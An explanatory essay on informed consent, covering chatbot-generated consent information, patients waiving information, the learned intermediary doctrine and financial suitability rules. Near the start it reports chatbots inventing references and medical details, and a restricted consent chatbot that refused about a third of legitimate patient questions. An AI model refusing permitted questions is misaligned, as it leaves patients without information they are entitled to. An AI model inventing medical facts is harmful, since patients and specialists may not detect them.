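
- In a study of orthopedic questions, GPT-4 made up 37 percent of the 27 references it gave.
- In a study of spinal surgery, 1.3 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained serious medical errors.
- Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked four chatbots about six cancer operations. Grok referred to a "rectal feeding tube" after removal of the esophagus, where patients are normally fed through the nose or directly into the bowel. In only one of the 24 answers did a chatbot offer to help the patient understand their own results.

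Many of these studies used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, which wrote consent information for 70 rheumatology patients in Beijing. Three specialists, who did not know which texts were AI-written, gave the AI texts a median quality score of 60 and the physicians' texts 50. But 27.1 percent of the AI texts contained invented information, while none of the physicians' texts did. Patients are unlikely to spot invented information if specialists can prefer texts that contain it.

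One way to reduce such errors is to restrict what the system may answer. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, built a chatbot that draws its answers from approved study documents and is designed to refuse questions it shouldn't answer, such as those requiring a clinician's judgment. It correctly refused 97 percent of 100 such questions but answered only 69 percent of 36 legitimate ones. An ordinary GPT-4 model with the consent form in its prompt refused 90 percent of the questions it shouldn't answer and answered all the legitimate ones. For a low-risk study, the ordinary model might well be more useful. The researchers have not yet tested whether either system helps participants understand a study.

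Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose that a doctor first discuss the patient's goals, and that the patient then talk to an AI system at home for as long as they like. The system would report the patient's questions and apparent misunderstandings to the doctor, who would address them before asking for consent. This might help patients who are afraid of wasting a doctor's time, but it is only a proposal, and the doctor would depend on the system to detect what the patient had missed.

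### Why these methods remain rare

The usual objection to doing more than handing over a form is that it takes time. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference in consultation length when patients used a decision aid before seeing the doctor. Using one during the consultation added about a minute and a half, which is not much when the decision is about a major operation but is 15 percent of a ten-minute appointment. AHRQ accepts that teach-back may take longer while staff are learning it.

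Teach-back can also be awkward. In interviews about sharing medical information, one expert guessed that about 20 percent of doctors use it, and another worried that it sounds condescending. In *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, a study of a training program, some hospital staff found it unnatural and felt insecure when they tried it with patients. Their working conditions also affected whether they learned it, so a training course alone may not be enough.

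Research forms stay long partly because several institutions control the wording. The companies that pay for trials worry about lawsuits, and ethics committees often insist on their own standard paragraphs. These average 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, according to Emanuel and colleagues, and few have been tested on readers. Committees can review a form but not the conversation that goes with it, which gives them a reason to put everything in the form. An AI system that words each answer anew is even harder to approve in advance, and Giorgi and colleagues say that committees have no guidance on how to approve one.

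Patients don't exert much pressure either, since most already feel well informed. Emanuel and colleagues hope lawyers will accept simpler forms, because a form that people don't understand should offer less protection against lawsuits. This may be optimistic in the United States, where courts look only at what the doctor disclosed. Still, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already adopted parts of the medium form in their standard templates.

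## Patients who leave the decision to the doctor or decline information

Decision aids and clearer forms help patients decide for themselves, but some patients would rather leave the decision to their doctor. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best may be giving up the decision, the information about it, or the power to refuse. Patients often give up the decision but keep the other two.

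Most patients want information even if they don't want to decide. *Teaching Shared Decision Making to Undergraduate Medical Students* (Tidhar and Benbassat, 2021) describes a 1998 review in which more than 92 percent of patients wanted to know about their illness. About half of these patients planned to leave the decisions to their doctor. Only 3 to 8 percent of all patients wanted a passive role with no information.

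There is less evidence about the power to refuse. *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* (Zizzo, Bell and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 65 people with early Parkinson's disease at a Canadian clinic and interviews with 20 of them. Those who wanted the doctor to make the final decision said they would still have to consent to it. One trusted the doctor's judgment even about putting electrodes in the brain, but added, "if I don't want it, I think the treatment won't happen." People also chose which decisions to give up. One left the medication dose to the doctor but insisted on deciding whether to move to a safer house.

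In the survey, though, about a third agreed that patients should go along with their doctor's advice even if they disagree with it. These patients could still refuse, but that protects them very little if they think refusing would be wrong. The sample was small and well educated, and came from a clinic that encourages patients to take part.

### The role patients want

Researchers usually ask patients who should make decisions: the patient, the doctor or both equally. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* (Brom, Hopmans and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 44 studies that also asked what role patients thought they had played. The studies covered 52 samples, mostly of cancer patients, and 45 of these reported preferences. Sharing the decision was the most popular choice in 26 samples, leaving it to the doctor in 14, and deciding alone or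 mostly alone in five. On average, fewer than half of patients chose sharing.

About 60 percent of patients got the role they wanted in the decision, though this ranged from 31 to 97 percent across the samples. Among patients who didn't, more wanted a bigger role than a smaller one in 36 samples, and more wanted a smaller role in nine.

| Average across samples (%) | Asked before the decision | Asked afterward |
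|---|---|---|
| Preferred to decide themselves | 28 | 21 |
| Preferred to share the decision | 44 | 43 |
| Preferred to leave it to the doctor | 29 | 36 |
| Got the role they wanted | 53 | 63 |
| Wanted more say than they had | 29 | 24 |
| Wanted less say than they had | 21 | 13 |

When researchers asked patients after the decision, the patients were more likely to prefer a passive role and to say they had got the role they wanted. Some may have come to trust their doctor, while others may have adjusted their preference to fit what had happened. The two columns come from different studies, so the patients or the decisions may also have differed.

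The wording of the question seems to matter more. Leaving the decision to the doctor was the most popular choice in 12 of the 29 samples asked about medical decisions in general, but in only two of the 15 asked about a particular decision, such as breast surgery. The 15 exclude seven samples that did not report preferences.

The patients in Zizzo and colleagues' study gave conflicting answers to general and specific questions. Fifty-seven percent agreed that they would want their doctor to take more control as their illness got worse. But in imaginary cases, they wanted more control over serious problems than over routine care. Their average score for wanting a say was 4.4 out of 10 for routine Parkinson's care, 4.9 when the disease had progressed, and 6.7 when it caused emotional distress. Perhaps the general question made them think of dementia, which would leave them unable to decide.

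Patients may also have become more eager to take part in decisions over time. According to Tidhar and Benbassat, a 2012 review found a preference for taking part in 71 percent of cases after 2000, up from 50 percent before. These are apparently percentages of studies in which most patients wanted to take part, not of patients.

### Whether passive patients really want to be passive

Older and less educated patients more often prefer to leave decisions to the doctor. Some have probably thought about it and trust their doctor's judgment. But Tidhar and Benbassat point out that doctors often underestimate how much poor and less educated patients want to know, and so involve them in fewer decisions. A patient who asks no questions may be content or may be hesitant to ask.

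People who use decision aids are less likely to leave the choice to their doctor, which suggests that some patients are passive because they are poorly informed. But informing patients may not be enough to give them more say. In one trial that Brom and colleagues reviewed, before seeing their oncologist, some cancer patients received a booklet about their rights and a list of questions to ask. Of these patients, 31 percent ended up with less say than they wanted, compared with 13 percent of the others. Perhaps the booklet raised their expectations without changing how their doctors behaved.

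Brom and colleagues worry that if doctors simply accept patients' preference for a passive role, older and less educated patients will get worse care. But they also cite studies in which patients pushed into deciding became more anxious or had more regrets. Tidhar and Benbassat suggest that doctors first ask what the patient already knows, and then whether she would like to hear the options or just be told what to do. A patient who has a real chance to hear the options and chooses the recommendation instead gives much better evidence of her preference than one who stays quiet.

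### Waiving information in law

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) binds the countries that have ratified it and entitles people to know any information collected about their health. Article 10(2) adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." Doctors must still ask these patients for consent, according to the treaty's *Explanatory Report*. A patient can validly consent to having a cyst removed, for example, without wanting to know what kind it is.

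The treaty lets national law restrict a patient's right to know, or override her wish not to know, in her own interests, for instance if she can prevent a disease only by learning that she is prone to it. The law may also do so to protect other people, such as those who might catch a disease from her.

New Zealand's law is less clear, as *Resolving the Uncertainty Following Harman v Director of Proceedings* (Crombie, 2020) explains. Its code of patients' rights forbids treatment without informed consent unless legislation, the common law or another part of the code allows it. The code does not mention waiving information.

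The question reached the High Court in a case involving a cosmetic surgeon named Harman. A patient had consulted him about a breast reduction and also asked about a tummy tuck. When he began to explain what he would cut, she told him she didn't want the "gory details," and he didn't press her. He performed both operations and liposuction on her arms at the same time. She developed infections, lost a nipple and has permanent scars.

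Harman had warned his patient about some risks of the breast reduction, including infection and scarring. But a disciplinary tribunal found that he had not made sure she understood how her obesity and the combination of operations increased the danger. In 2009 Justice Wild upheld the finding that she had not given informed consent. He called the law on waiving information "uncertain," but thought that surgeons should probably insist on patients hearing enough detail, at least before major, high-risk surgery. RANZCOG's *Consent and provision of information NZ* (2016), guidance from the college of obstetricians and gynaecologists, repeats the court's warning that a patient's waiver may not be enough for the procedure to go ahead.

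Crombie thinks Wild gave too little weight to judges in other countries. In 1980 the Supreme Court of Canada saw "no difficulty" in a surgeon operating on a patient who waives any question of risks. Three years later, a South Australian court said doctors need not inflict information on patients who don't want it, provided they take reasonable care to judge the patient's real wishes. In *Montgomery*, the British judges required doctors to disclose material risks but accepted that a patient may choose not to discuss them. None of these cases was decided on the basis of a waiver, so the remarks don't bind later courts.

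*Harman* was a poor case for settling the question. Peter Skegg, a New Zealand law professor whom Crombie quotes, points out that refusing the gory details hardly amounts to waiving information about risks. A patient may not want to picture the surgeon's cuts but still want to know that her weight makes the operation more dangerous.

The Medical Council of New Zealand, which sets standards for doctors, had already accepted in 2002 that patients may choose not to discuss the details of a procedure. In its 2019 statement, the Council tells doctors to ask patients why they are declining information, record the answer, and let them know they can change their minds. Crombie would go further and require patients to know more before waiving information about a serious or likely risk. This rule would have protected Harman's patient, but it forces the most information on patients who may be declining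 it because it frightens them. One of Crombie's draft waivers could be a compromise. In it, the patient acknowledges that she is giving up information about "major risks" without hearing what they are.

### The argument over a right not to know

Philosophers disagree about whether patients have a right not to know, especially when the information is genetic. In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2021) discuss a case that Roberto Andorno described in 2004, in which Peter takes part in a study but doesn't want to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Andorno holds that Peter's explicit choice can express his autonomy, so the researchers should respect it.

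Critics think autonomy cannot justify ignorance. Harris and Keywood argue that people who lack information crucial to their choices are "not in a position to be self-governing." Rosamond Rhodes argues that someone who chooses ignorance leaves their future to chance, and that a right to determine one's own course can't justify declining to determine it. Savulescu himself argued in 2001 that people need true beliefs to choose how their lives should go.

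Davies and Savulescu answer that deciding whether to receive information is different from deciding what to do with it. Suppose a woman's father has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited condition, so she has a 50 percent chance of developing it. She can learn exactly what the disease does and still decline a genetic test for it, because she would rather live in hope. That decision is well informed, even though it leaves her less able to plan for old age.

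They also argue that autonomy comes in degrees, so a patient who declines information may be less autonomous than he could be but still have enough control over his life. Suppose Joe declines a Huntington's test today, while Elizabeth lived in the nineteenth century, when no test existed. If Joe lacks autonomy because he doesn't know his result, then so did Elizabeth and nearly everyone else in history. If autonomy required only the information people can reasonably get, Elizabeth would have been autonomous and Joe would not be, although he knows everything she knew and more.

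This defense does not cover a patient who has no idea what she is refusing. If a doctor says only that something has come up in her test results, and she declines to hear more, Davies and Savulescu don't think she has made even a minimally informed decision. But a more specific offer may reveal the news, because asking a patient whether she wants to know about a particular disease suggests that she might have it. Doctors can sometimes avoid this by making the same offer to everyone, as they do with screening for Down's syndrome in pregnancy.

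Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, defends patients' right not to know while accepting that using it may sometimes be wrong. A patient who avoids a diagnosis may let a treatable disease get worse, at other taxpayers' expense, and may have a moral obligation to find out. But her doctor usually can't tell whether her reasons are good, and people can have a right to do something wrong. Davies holds that only health professionals can violate the right, so a father who tells his daughter about his own genetic disease does not. Serious harm to someone else can also override the right.

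In *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, Mirshekari and Zargari (2025) reject a separate right not to know, arguing that human rights law already protects people from unwanted information and that a right to something doesn't imply a right to its opposite. A right to basic education, for instance, does not seem to include an equally strong right to refuse it. They also warn that ignorance can endanger others, as when someone avoids an HIV test but continues to have sex. Genetic information is especially hard to keep from someone, because a sister's symptoms may reveal what her brother doesn't want to know.

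Mirshekari and Zargari's points about other people are strong objections to an absolute right not to know, but Davies doesn't defend one. Their argument that the right is redundant weakens their case that it is dangerous. If existing law already stops doctors from forcing information on patients, patients can remain ignorant whether or not anyone calls this a separate right. Mirshekari and Zargari also maintain that the Convention creates no such right, since it refers only to people's wishes. But the official commentary explicitly refers to a "right not to know."

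### What a valid delegation requires

The case for letting patients leave a decision to someone else is strongest when they choose to do so explicitly, know who will decide, set limits, and can change their minds.

An explicit choice matters because silence is weak evidence of what a patient wants. She also has to know that there is a decision to make, so a patient who thinks surgery is the only treatment has not left the choice of treatment to her surgeon.

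Patients also need to know whom they are trusting. Some of the patients Zizzo and colleagues studied were willing to delegate because they had come to trust a particular doctor. That trust does not give every doctor at the hospital permission to decide. The patient may also be wrong about her own doctor's interests, for instance if she doesn't know that he earns more from one of the treatments.

Limits prevent a doctor from treating a narrow permission as a general one. A patient who lets her neurologist adjust a dose has not agreed to brain surgery, and one who declines details of an operation has not necessarily declined to hear that it could kill her. The Supreme Court of Canada considers surgery a battery if it goes beyond what the patient agreed to, except in an emergency.

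Finally, the patient must be able to take the decision back. Article 5 of the Convention allows people to withdraw consent at any time, but the Council of Europe accepts that a surgeon may have to continue an operation if stopping would seriously endanger the patient. A patient who has left the choice of operation to her surgeon should therefore learn what he has chosen while she can still safely refuse it.

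## Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A patient who relies on her doctor's judgment also relies on whoever informed the doctor. For a new drug, that is often the company selling it. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products about hidden dangers, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices, American law requires them to warn the doctor instead. Under this rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine, the doctor judges whether the treatment suits the patient and explains its risks, and the patient decides.

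A patient who wasn't warned can sue the manufacturer if it didn't adequately warn her doctor. If it did and the doctor didn't tell her, she can sue only the doctor.

### Why courts rely on the doctor

A New York court applied the rule in 1948, when it dismissed a claim over the death of a thirteen-month-old who had received too large a dose of a prescription suppository. The court saw no reason to expect that a doctor who relied on the manufacturer's information would prescribe without knowing what it said, but it offered no evidence for this view.

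The term "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). Maxine Cornish, who had lost her sight to a rare side effect of a drug, won the case. The manufacturer objected to a jury instruction that said drug makers had a duty to warn doctors about the few people who were unusually sensitive. The appeals court answered that a patient's doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer." It reasoned that a warning was more useful with a doctor involved, because a doctor who knew the early symptoms would have had an excellent chance of preventing the injury.

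The usual modern statement of the doctrine is section 6 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the law in 1998. The main reason it gives for the doctrine is that doctors can understand a drug's risks and weigh them against its benefits for a particular patient. Once the manufacturer has warned the doctor, the doctor must tell the patient enough to make "an informed choice as to therapy."

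Courts have added that manufacturers can't easily reach patients and that direct warnings might interfere with the doctor-patient relationship. In 1971 a California court gave a less attractive reason, that patients might misunderstand a technical warning and refuse a drug they needed to survive. *Canterbury* rejected much the same argument from doctors a year later. The risk of misunderstanding is a better reason to have a doctor explain the warning than to keep it from the patient.

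Warning the doctor instead of the patient assumes that the doctor receives and reads the warning, has time to use it, knows the patient, and is independent of the seller. Courts have made exceptions where some of these conditions were missing. Section 6 itself requires a manufacturer to warn patients directly if the manufacturer has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

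### Vaccines, contraceptives and advertising

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralyzed from the waist down. The Surgeon General had reported six months earlier that this type of vaccine caused less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. Wyeth, the manufacturer, put the report on an insert packed with each 100-dose bottle, and its salesman discussed the risk with the medical society that organized the clinics. But West Yellowstone had no doctor, and the pharmacist who gave out the vaccine did not read the insert. The posters urged people to "KO Polio" without mentioning the risk.

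Wyeth argued that any sensible person would have accepted such a small risk. But public health officials expected only about 0.9 natural cases per million people over 20 that year, so Davis was about as likely to get polio with the vaccine as without it. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Merrill (1968) held that this was a real choice and that Davis was entitled to make it. Since no doctor was weighing the risk for each person, Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine, for instance through posters or a form to sign. A dissenting judge thought Wyeth had done enough by informing the medical society, which then decided to go ahead. Merrill answered that neither the manufacturer nor the society could make this choice for everyone who came.

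Contraceptives are a less extreme case, because a doctor does prescribe them. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts held that manufacturers of birth control pills must warn women directly. A woman often asks for the pill herself and may see the prescriber only once a year, so the doctor has less influence on the decision and fewer chances to notice a problem. Federal rules already required a patient leaflet in every package, so it was hard to argue that manufacturers couldn't reach patients.

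Advertising to patients further weakens the argument for warning only doctors. *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (O'Hern, 1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin. Writing for a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court, O'Hern refused to apply the doctrine to drugs that manufacturers advertise directly to patients. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising in 1998, so they could hardly claim they had no way to reach patients. Nor could they easily object that warnings would intrude on the doctor's relationship with a patient when their advertisements told patients to ask for drugs by name.

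Washington's highest court declined to adopt the New Jersey exception in 2022, and a product liability lawyer quoted by MedCity News said that no other state had one. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a doctor still has to decide that an advertised drug suits the patient before prescribing it. But doctors complain that patients who have seen an advertisement press them to prescribe the drug.

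Manufacturers can also pressure doctors. Some courts have made an exception for drugs that a company has overpromoted to the medical profession, because heavy promotion can lead doctors to disregard a printed warning. A doctor's expertise protects the patient less if the seller has influenced how the doctor uses it, as with advisers who have conflicts of interest.

### West Virginia's rejection of the doctrine

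On May 19, 1999, Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed her Propulsid, a brand of the stomach drug cisapride, and gave her free samples from representatives of its manufacturer, Janssen. She died suddenly on the third day after she began taking it. Her estate sued the doctor and Janssen. Janssen said that it had adequately warned the doctor and that the doctor should not have prescribed the drug to her, given her illnesses and other medicines. The doctor blamed Janssen's warnings.

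Janssen asked West Virginia's highest court to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine, and the court refused, three to two. Chief Justice Davis (2007), in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, called the usual reasons for it "largely outdated and unpersuasive." Spending on advertising drugs to consumers had risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001. The doctrine also needed so many exceptions that Davis saw no benefit in adopting it. Davis reasoned that manufacturers profited from the drugs and knew their dangers, so they should warn the people who took them. If the doctor was also at fault, the court could divide the damages between the doctor and the manufacturer.

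A concurring justice on the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals added that the doctrine could leave a small-town doctor solely responsible for an injury while a far richer manufacturer paid nothing.

Critics objected that the case did not involve consumer advertising, as the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* points out. The criticism is fair because an exception for advertised drugs would have dealt with much of what worried the court. Davis also didn't show that patients would read or understand the new warnings, and the evidence on loan forms and software licenses suggests that many would not. But a short, direct warning that named the illnesses and medicines that made the drug dangerous might have helped a patient like Gellner.

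The West Virginia Legislature later overruled the court with *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, a statute that took effect in May 2016. Under the statute, a patient must prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to warn health care providers who could have reduced the risk. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, found in its survey *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* that the doctrine now has some legal support in every state. The firm counted 40 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, where the highest court or the legislature has adopted it.

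### Whether doctors act on warnings

Cisapride also provides one of the best-known tests of whether warnings change what doctors prescribe. The drug could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in people with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines. In June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strengthened the label warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about it. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions in the year before and the year after, using records from two managed care organizations and a state Medicaid program.

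Before the warning, 26, 30 and 60 percent of cisapride users at the three sites had a condition or another prescription that meant they should not have been taking it. Afterward, 24, 28 and 58 percent did. The warning made little difference even among patients who were just starting the drug, so any reluctance among doctors to stop a drug that seemed to be working can't fully explain the small change. Gellner received her prescription eleven months after the warning.

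Some of these doctors may have known about the danger and judged that the benefit was worth it. Others may have missed a medicine that a different doctor had prescribed. The records don't show which doctors did either of these things and which never read the warning, but most of the people the stronger label was supposed to protect still received the drug.

Other warnings have worked better. A 2012 systematic review by Dusetzina and colleagues found that some FDA warnings had a strong and immediate effect, while many had a delayed effect or none. The assumption that doctors act on warnings therefore holds for only some warnings, and a court can't tell which ones from the label alone.

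Evidence also suggests that doctors often don't pass warnings on. In a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, which the New Jersey court cited, only a third said their doctor had told them about the dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. Some of the others may have forgotten being told, so the share who were told was probably higher.

### *Himes v. Somatics*

Suppose a manufacturer fails to warn a doctor about a serious risk, but the doctor testifies that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. Many courts would rule against the patient, because a better warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation. But in 2024 the California Supreme Court held that a better warning might still have changed the patient's mind.

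Michelle Himes had severe depression. At least nine drugs had failed to help her, and she had been in the hospital several times. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. Himes says she was warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn Fidaleo of these risks.

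A federal trial judge ruled for Somatics because Fidaleo's testimony indicated that he would have recommended ECT even if he had been warned. The federal appeals court agreed that a warning would not have changed his recommendation, but thought a jury could find that he would have passed it on to Himes. It asked the California Supreme Court whether that was enough under state law.

Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, writing for a unanimous court, first rejected Himes's argument that Somatics should have warned her directly once it had failed to warn her doctor. The duty still ran only to the doctor. But she could prove that the missing warning caused her injury by showing two things:

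1. Fidaleo would have told her about the risk if Somatics had warned him.
2. An objectively prudent person in her position would then have declined ECT, even though Fidaleo still recommended it.

Somatics argued that the doctrine exists because patients rely on doctors' expertise, so only the doctor's decision mattered. Groban replied that if this were right, there would be no need for informed consent. A patient may still refuse a treatment that a doctor is willing to prescribe.

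The doctor's opinion still matters a great deal, because the jury has to imagine the whole conversation in which the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning. The doctor could have put the risk in context, compared it with the alternatives and explained why he thought the treatment worthwhile. Groban told courts to consider how ill the patient was, how well established the treatment was, what else she had tried and how much she stood to gain. He accepted that a prudent person would rarely refuse a treatment that her doctor considered a last resort to save her life.

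Himes wanted the court to ask what she herself would have done. Groban rejected this test because injured patients are likely to say, sincerely or not, that they would have refused the treatment. But under an objective test, a patient who would have refused may lose because a jury thinks most prudent people would have agreed. Groban reduced this problem by requiring juries to consider the patient's own circumstances. He cited a man with paraplegia who depended on his arms to move around. A jury could reasonably find that someone in his position would have refused a shoulder procedure if he had known it might tear the joint's tendons or break a bone.

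### Decisions since *Himes*

The case went back to the federal trial judge, who decided in October 2024 that a jury should hear it. Fidaleo had testified that he would "have to see" a warning about losing the ability to form new memories, but would tell patients about the risk and add it to his consent form. On the second question, Himes had evidence that she had never tried individual therapy and that experts disputed ECT's long-term safety.

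*California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post Himes* (2024), a post on the defense lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law, argues that this ruling is wrong because nobody had offered Himes individual therapy, so a person in her position would not have known about it. This objection seems weak, since Groban had expressly told courts to consider the alternatives and how far the patient had tried them. It is harder to say whether therapy was a realistic alternative for someone so ill, and that question is reasonable to leave to a jury.

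A patient who proves that the manufacturer failed to warn can still lose on causation. Jeffrey Thelen, who had nearly 100 ECT treatments, also sued Somatics over memory loss. The jury found that the company had failed to warn of the risks but not that this had caused his injuries, according to Wisner Baum, Himes's law firm. A federal appeals court ruled for Somatics in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *ECT Patient's Bid to Revive Brain Damage Suit Fails at 11th Cir* (2025) reports.

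*Himes* has had some influence on other cases. *From Pharma to Produce* (Boranian and Johansen, 2026) describes a California case against Merck that survived because the company had no evidence that the doctors would have withheld a stronger warning from their patients. A federal judge in Massachusetts also cited *Himes* in a case under Pennsylvania law.

Courts have had more trouble with patients who see several doctors. In a case from Washington, a man had a stroke after taking a 20 mg Cialis pill that his urologist had prescribed years earlier. His primary care doctor had since prescribed 5 mg pills. The urologist testified that a stronger warning would not have changed his prescription, but the primary care doctor said it would have changed his, given the man's family history. Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) reports that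 a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer in March 2026 because the company had no duty to warn doctors who hadn't prescribed the pill in question. This rule is clear, but it did not require a warning to the doctor who said he would have acted on one.

Groban did not decide what happens if the doctor never reads the manufacturer's warnings, which Somatics said was true of Fidaleo. In September 2024 a federal judge in California held in *Canty v. DePuy Orthopaedics* that this defeats the patient's claim. The surgeon could not recall relying on any document from the company that made the implant, although he had consulted for it. Steven Boranian, a defense lawyer, doesn't see how anyone could conclude otherwise, since a stronger warning can't affect someone who doesn't read warnings.

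If a doctor ignores a manufacturer's written warning, a court can soundly conclude that a better warning would not have prevented the patient's injury, provided that the only possible improvement was better wording. But a manufacturer can also send representatives to explain a danger in person, as it does to promote its products. If courts consider only the document, manufacturers will be safest from lawsuits when doctors ignore their warnings, even though the doctrine protects those doctors' patients least.

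## Duties on financial firms that do not depend on the customer's understanding

A warning helps only if someone reads and acts on it, and neither doctors nor borrowers reliably do. Financial regulators have therefore added duties that a firm can breach even after it has handed over every required document. They govern what the firm finds out about its customers, what it recommends to them and how it designs what it sells.

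An adviser with a suitability duty may recommend only what fits the client's needs, finances and tolerance for risk. A best-interest duty also requires the adviser to act for the client's benefit and not put their own interests first. People who buy without advice may get only an appropriateness test, in which the firm checks whether they have the knowledge and experience to understand a product's risks.

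### Suitability and appropriateness in the EU

Article 25 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, imposes a suitability duty on firms when they give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio. It also contains an appropriateness test, which applies to other investment services, according to the *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

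To assess suitability, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances (including how much she could afford to lose), and her goals and risk tolerance. It then checks whether the product serves those goals, whether she could bear the losses and whether she can understand the risks. If the product fails any of these checks, or the firm can't get the information, it must not recommend the product. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* tell firms to explain that the assessment is the firm's responsibility, so a client's belief that a product suits her is not enough to establish that it does.

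The appropriateness test covers only the client's knowledge and experience. Better Regulation's *Article 55 Provisions common to the assessment of suitability or appropriateness*, which reproduces the British version of the detailed rules, lists what the firm should ask, including which services and products the client is familiar with and how often and how much she has traded.

If a client seems not to understand the risks, or doesn't answer, the firm must warn her. ESMA's text of Article 25 allows a standardized warning. The client may then go ahead if the firm accepts her order, and the firm must keep a record of the warning. ESMA explains that for simpler products, a firm can often skip the test if it tells the client it is doing so.

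### The same customer with and without an adviser

A hypothetical customer has €6,000 in savings, which she will need next year for the deposit on an apartment. She has never traded, and she wants to put €1,000 into a contract for difference, a bet on how far the price of something will move. With leverage of ten to one, she takes the gains and losses on €10,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 4 percent, she loses €400, or 40 percent of her stake.

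| | She orders it herself | She asks an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must ask about | Knowledge and experience | Knowledge and experience, finances, goals and tolerance for risk |
| If she doesn't understand leverage | It must warn her | It may not recommend the product |
| If she can't afford the loss | The test does not cover this | It may not recommend the product |
| If she won't answer | It must warn her | It may not recommend the product |
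| Whether she can still buy it | Yes, if the broker accepts her order | Yes, by ordering it herself |

A former derivatives trader with the same savings and plans would probably pass the appropriateness test without a warning, although he could not afford the loss any better than she could.

An adviser cannot avoid the suitability duty by having a customer sign a statement that she understands the risks. But if he refuses to recommend a product, she can still order it online, where she would get only a standardized warning. That warning may not deter many people, given that few shoppers open a software license, though a warning that interrupts an order is harder to miss.

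The law is therefore strictest where a customer is relying on someone's judgment. This makes some sense, because a recommendation gives her an extra reason to buy, and she may be unable to tell when the recommendation is bad. But it leaves people who can't afford an adviser with weaker protection. Other rules limit the leverage that brokers can offer, however much a customer wants.

### Regulation Best Interest

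American brokers have had a best-interest duty toward ordinary clients since June 2020, when they had to start complying with the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. It has four parts:

1. **Disclosure.** When or before a broker makes a recommendation, he must tell the client in writing about fees, conflicts of interest and any limits on what he recommends.
2. **Care.** He must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this client's best interest.
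3. **Conflicts of interest.** The firm must identify its conflicts and at least disclose them. It must reduce those that tempt individual brokers to put themselves first, and get rid of sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.
4. **Compliance.** The firm must have written policies and procedures designed to make it follow the whole rule.

A broker has to meet all four obligations, so disclosing a conflict can't make up for a bad recommendation. This matters because advisers in some experiments exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict.

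The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligation sets out how brokers and investment advisers should make a recommendation. They must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs themselves and can't simply rely on their firm's approved list. They must also learn about the client's finances, goals, experience and tolerance for risk. They should then compare reasonably available alternatives, starting with a broad range and narrowing it to suit the client, and comparing only the share classes of a single fund is probably not enough.

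A financial professional must always consider cost when recommending an investment, but the cheapest option isn't automatically the best one. If the professional can't get the necessary information about the client, they should generally not recommend anything. SEC staff judge a recommendation on the facts at the time it was made, so recommending an investment that later loses money is not necessarily a breach.

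Suppose the woman with €6,000 lived in the United States and asked a broker about a leveraged fund. Regulation Best Interest would require him to compare it with other ways of saving for an apartment, and he probably could not reasonably recommend it. If she ordered the fund on her own, the rule would not protect her, because it applies only to recommendations.

### The UK Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, even when they sell without advice. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial goals.

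In practice, a firm first decides whom a product is for. It then designs the product, its price, its communications and its customer support for those people, collects evidence on how they fare, and fixes what isn't working. If the firm fails to do this, the FCA can intervene or open an investigation. Customers can't sue over a breach of the duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

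The duty would not necessarily stop a beginner from buying a leveraged product. But if a broker's records showed that beginners often clicked past its warning and lost money they needed, the broker would have to consider whether its marketing or sign-up process was causing foreseeable harm. It might add what the FCA calls "positive friction," a short pause that gives customers time to reconsider.

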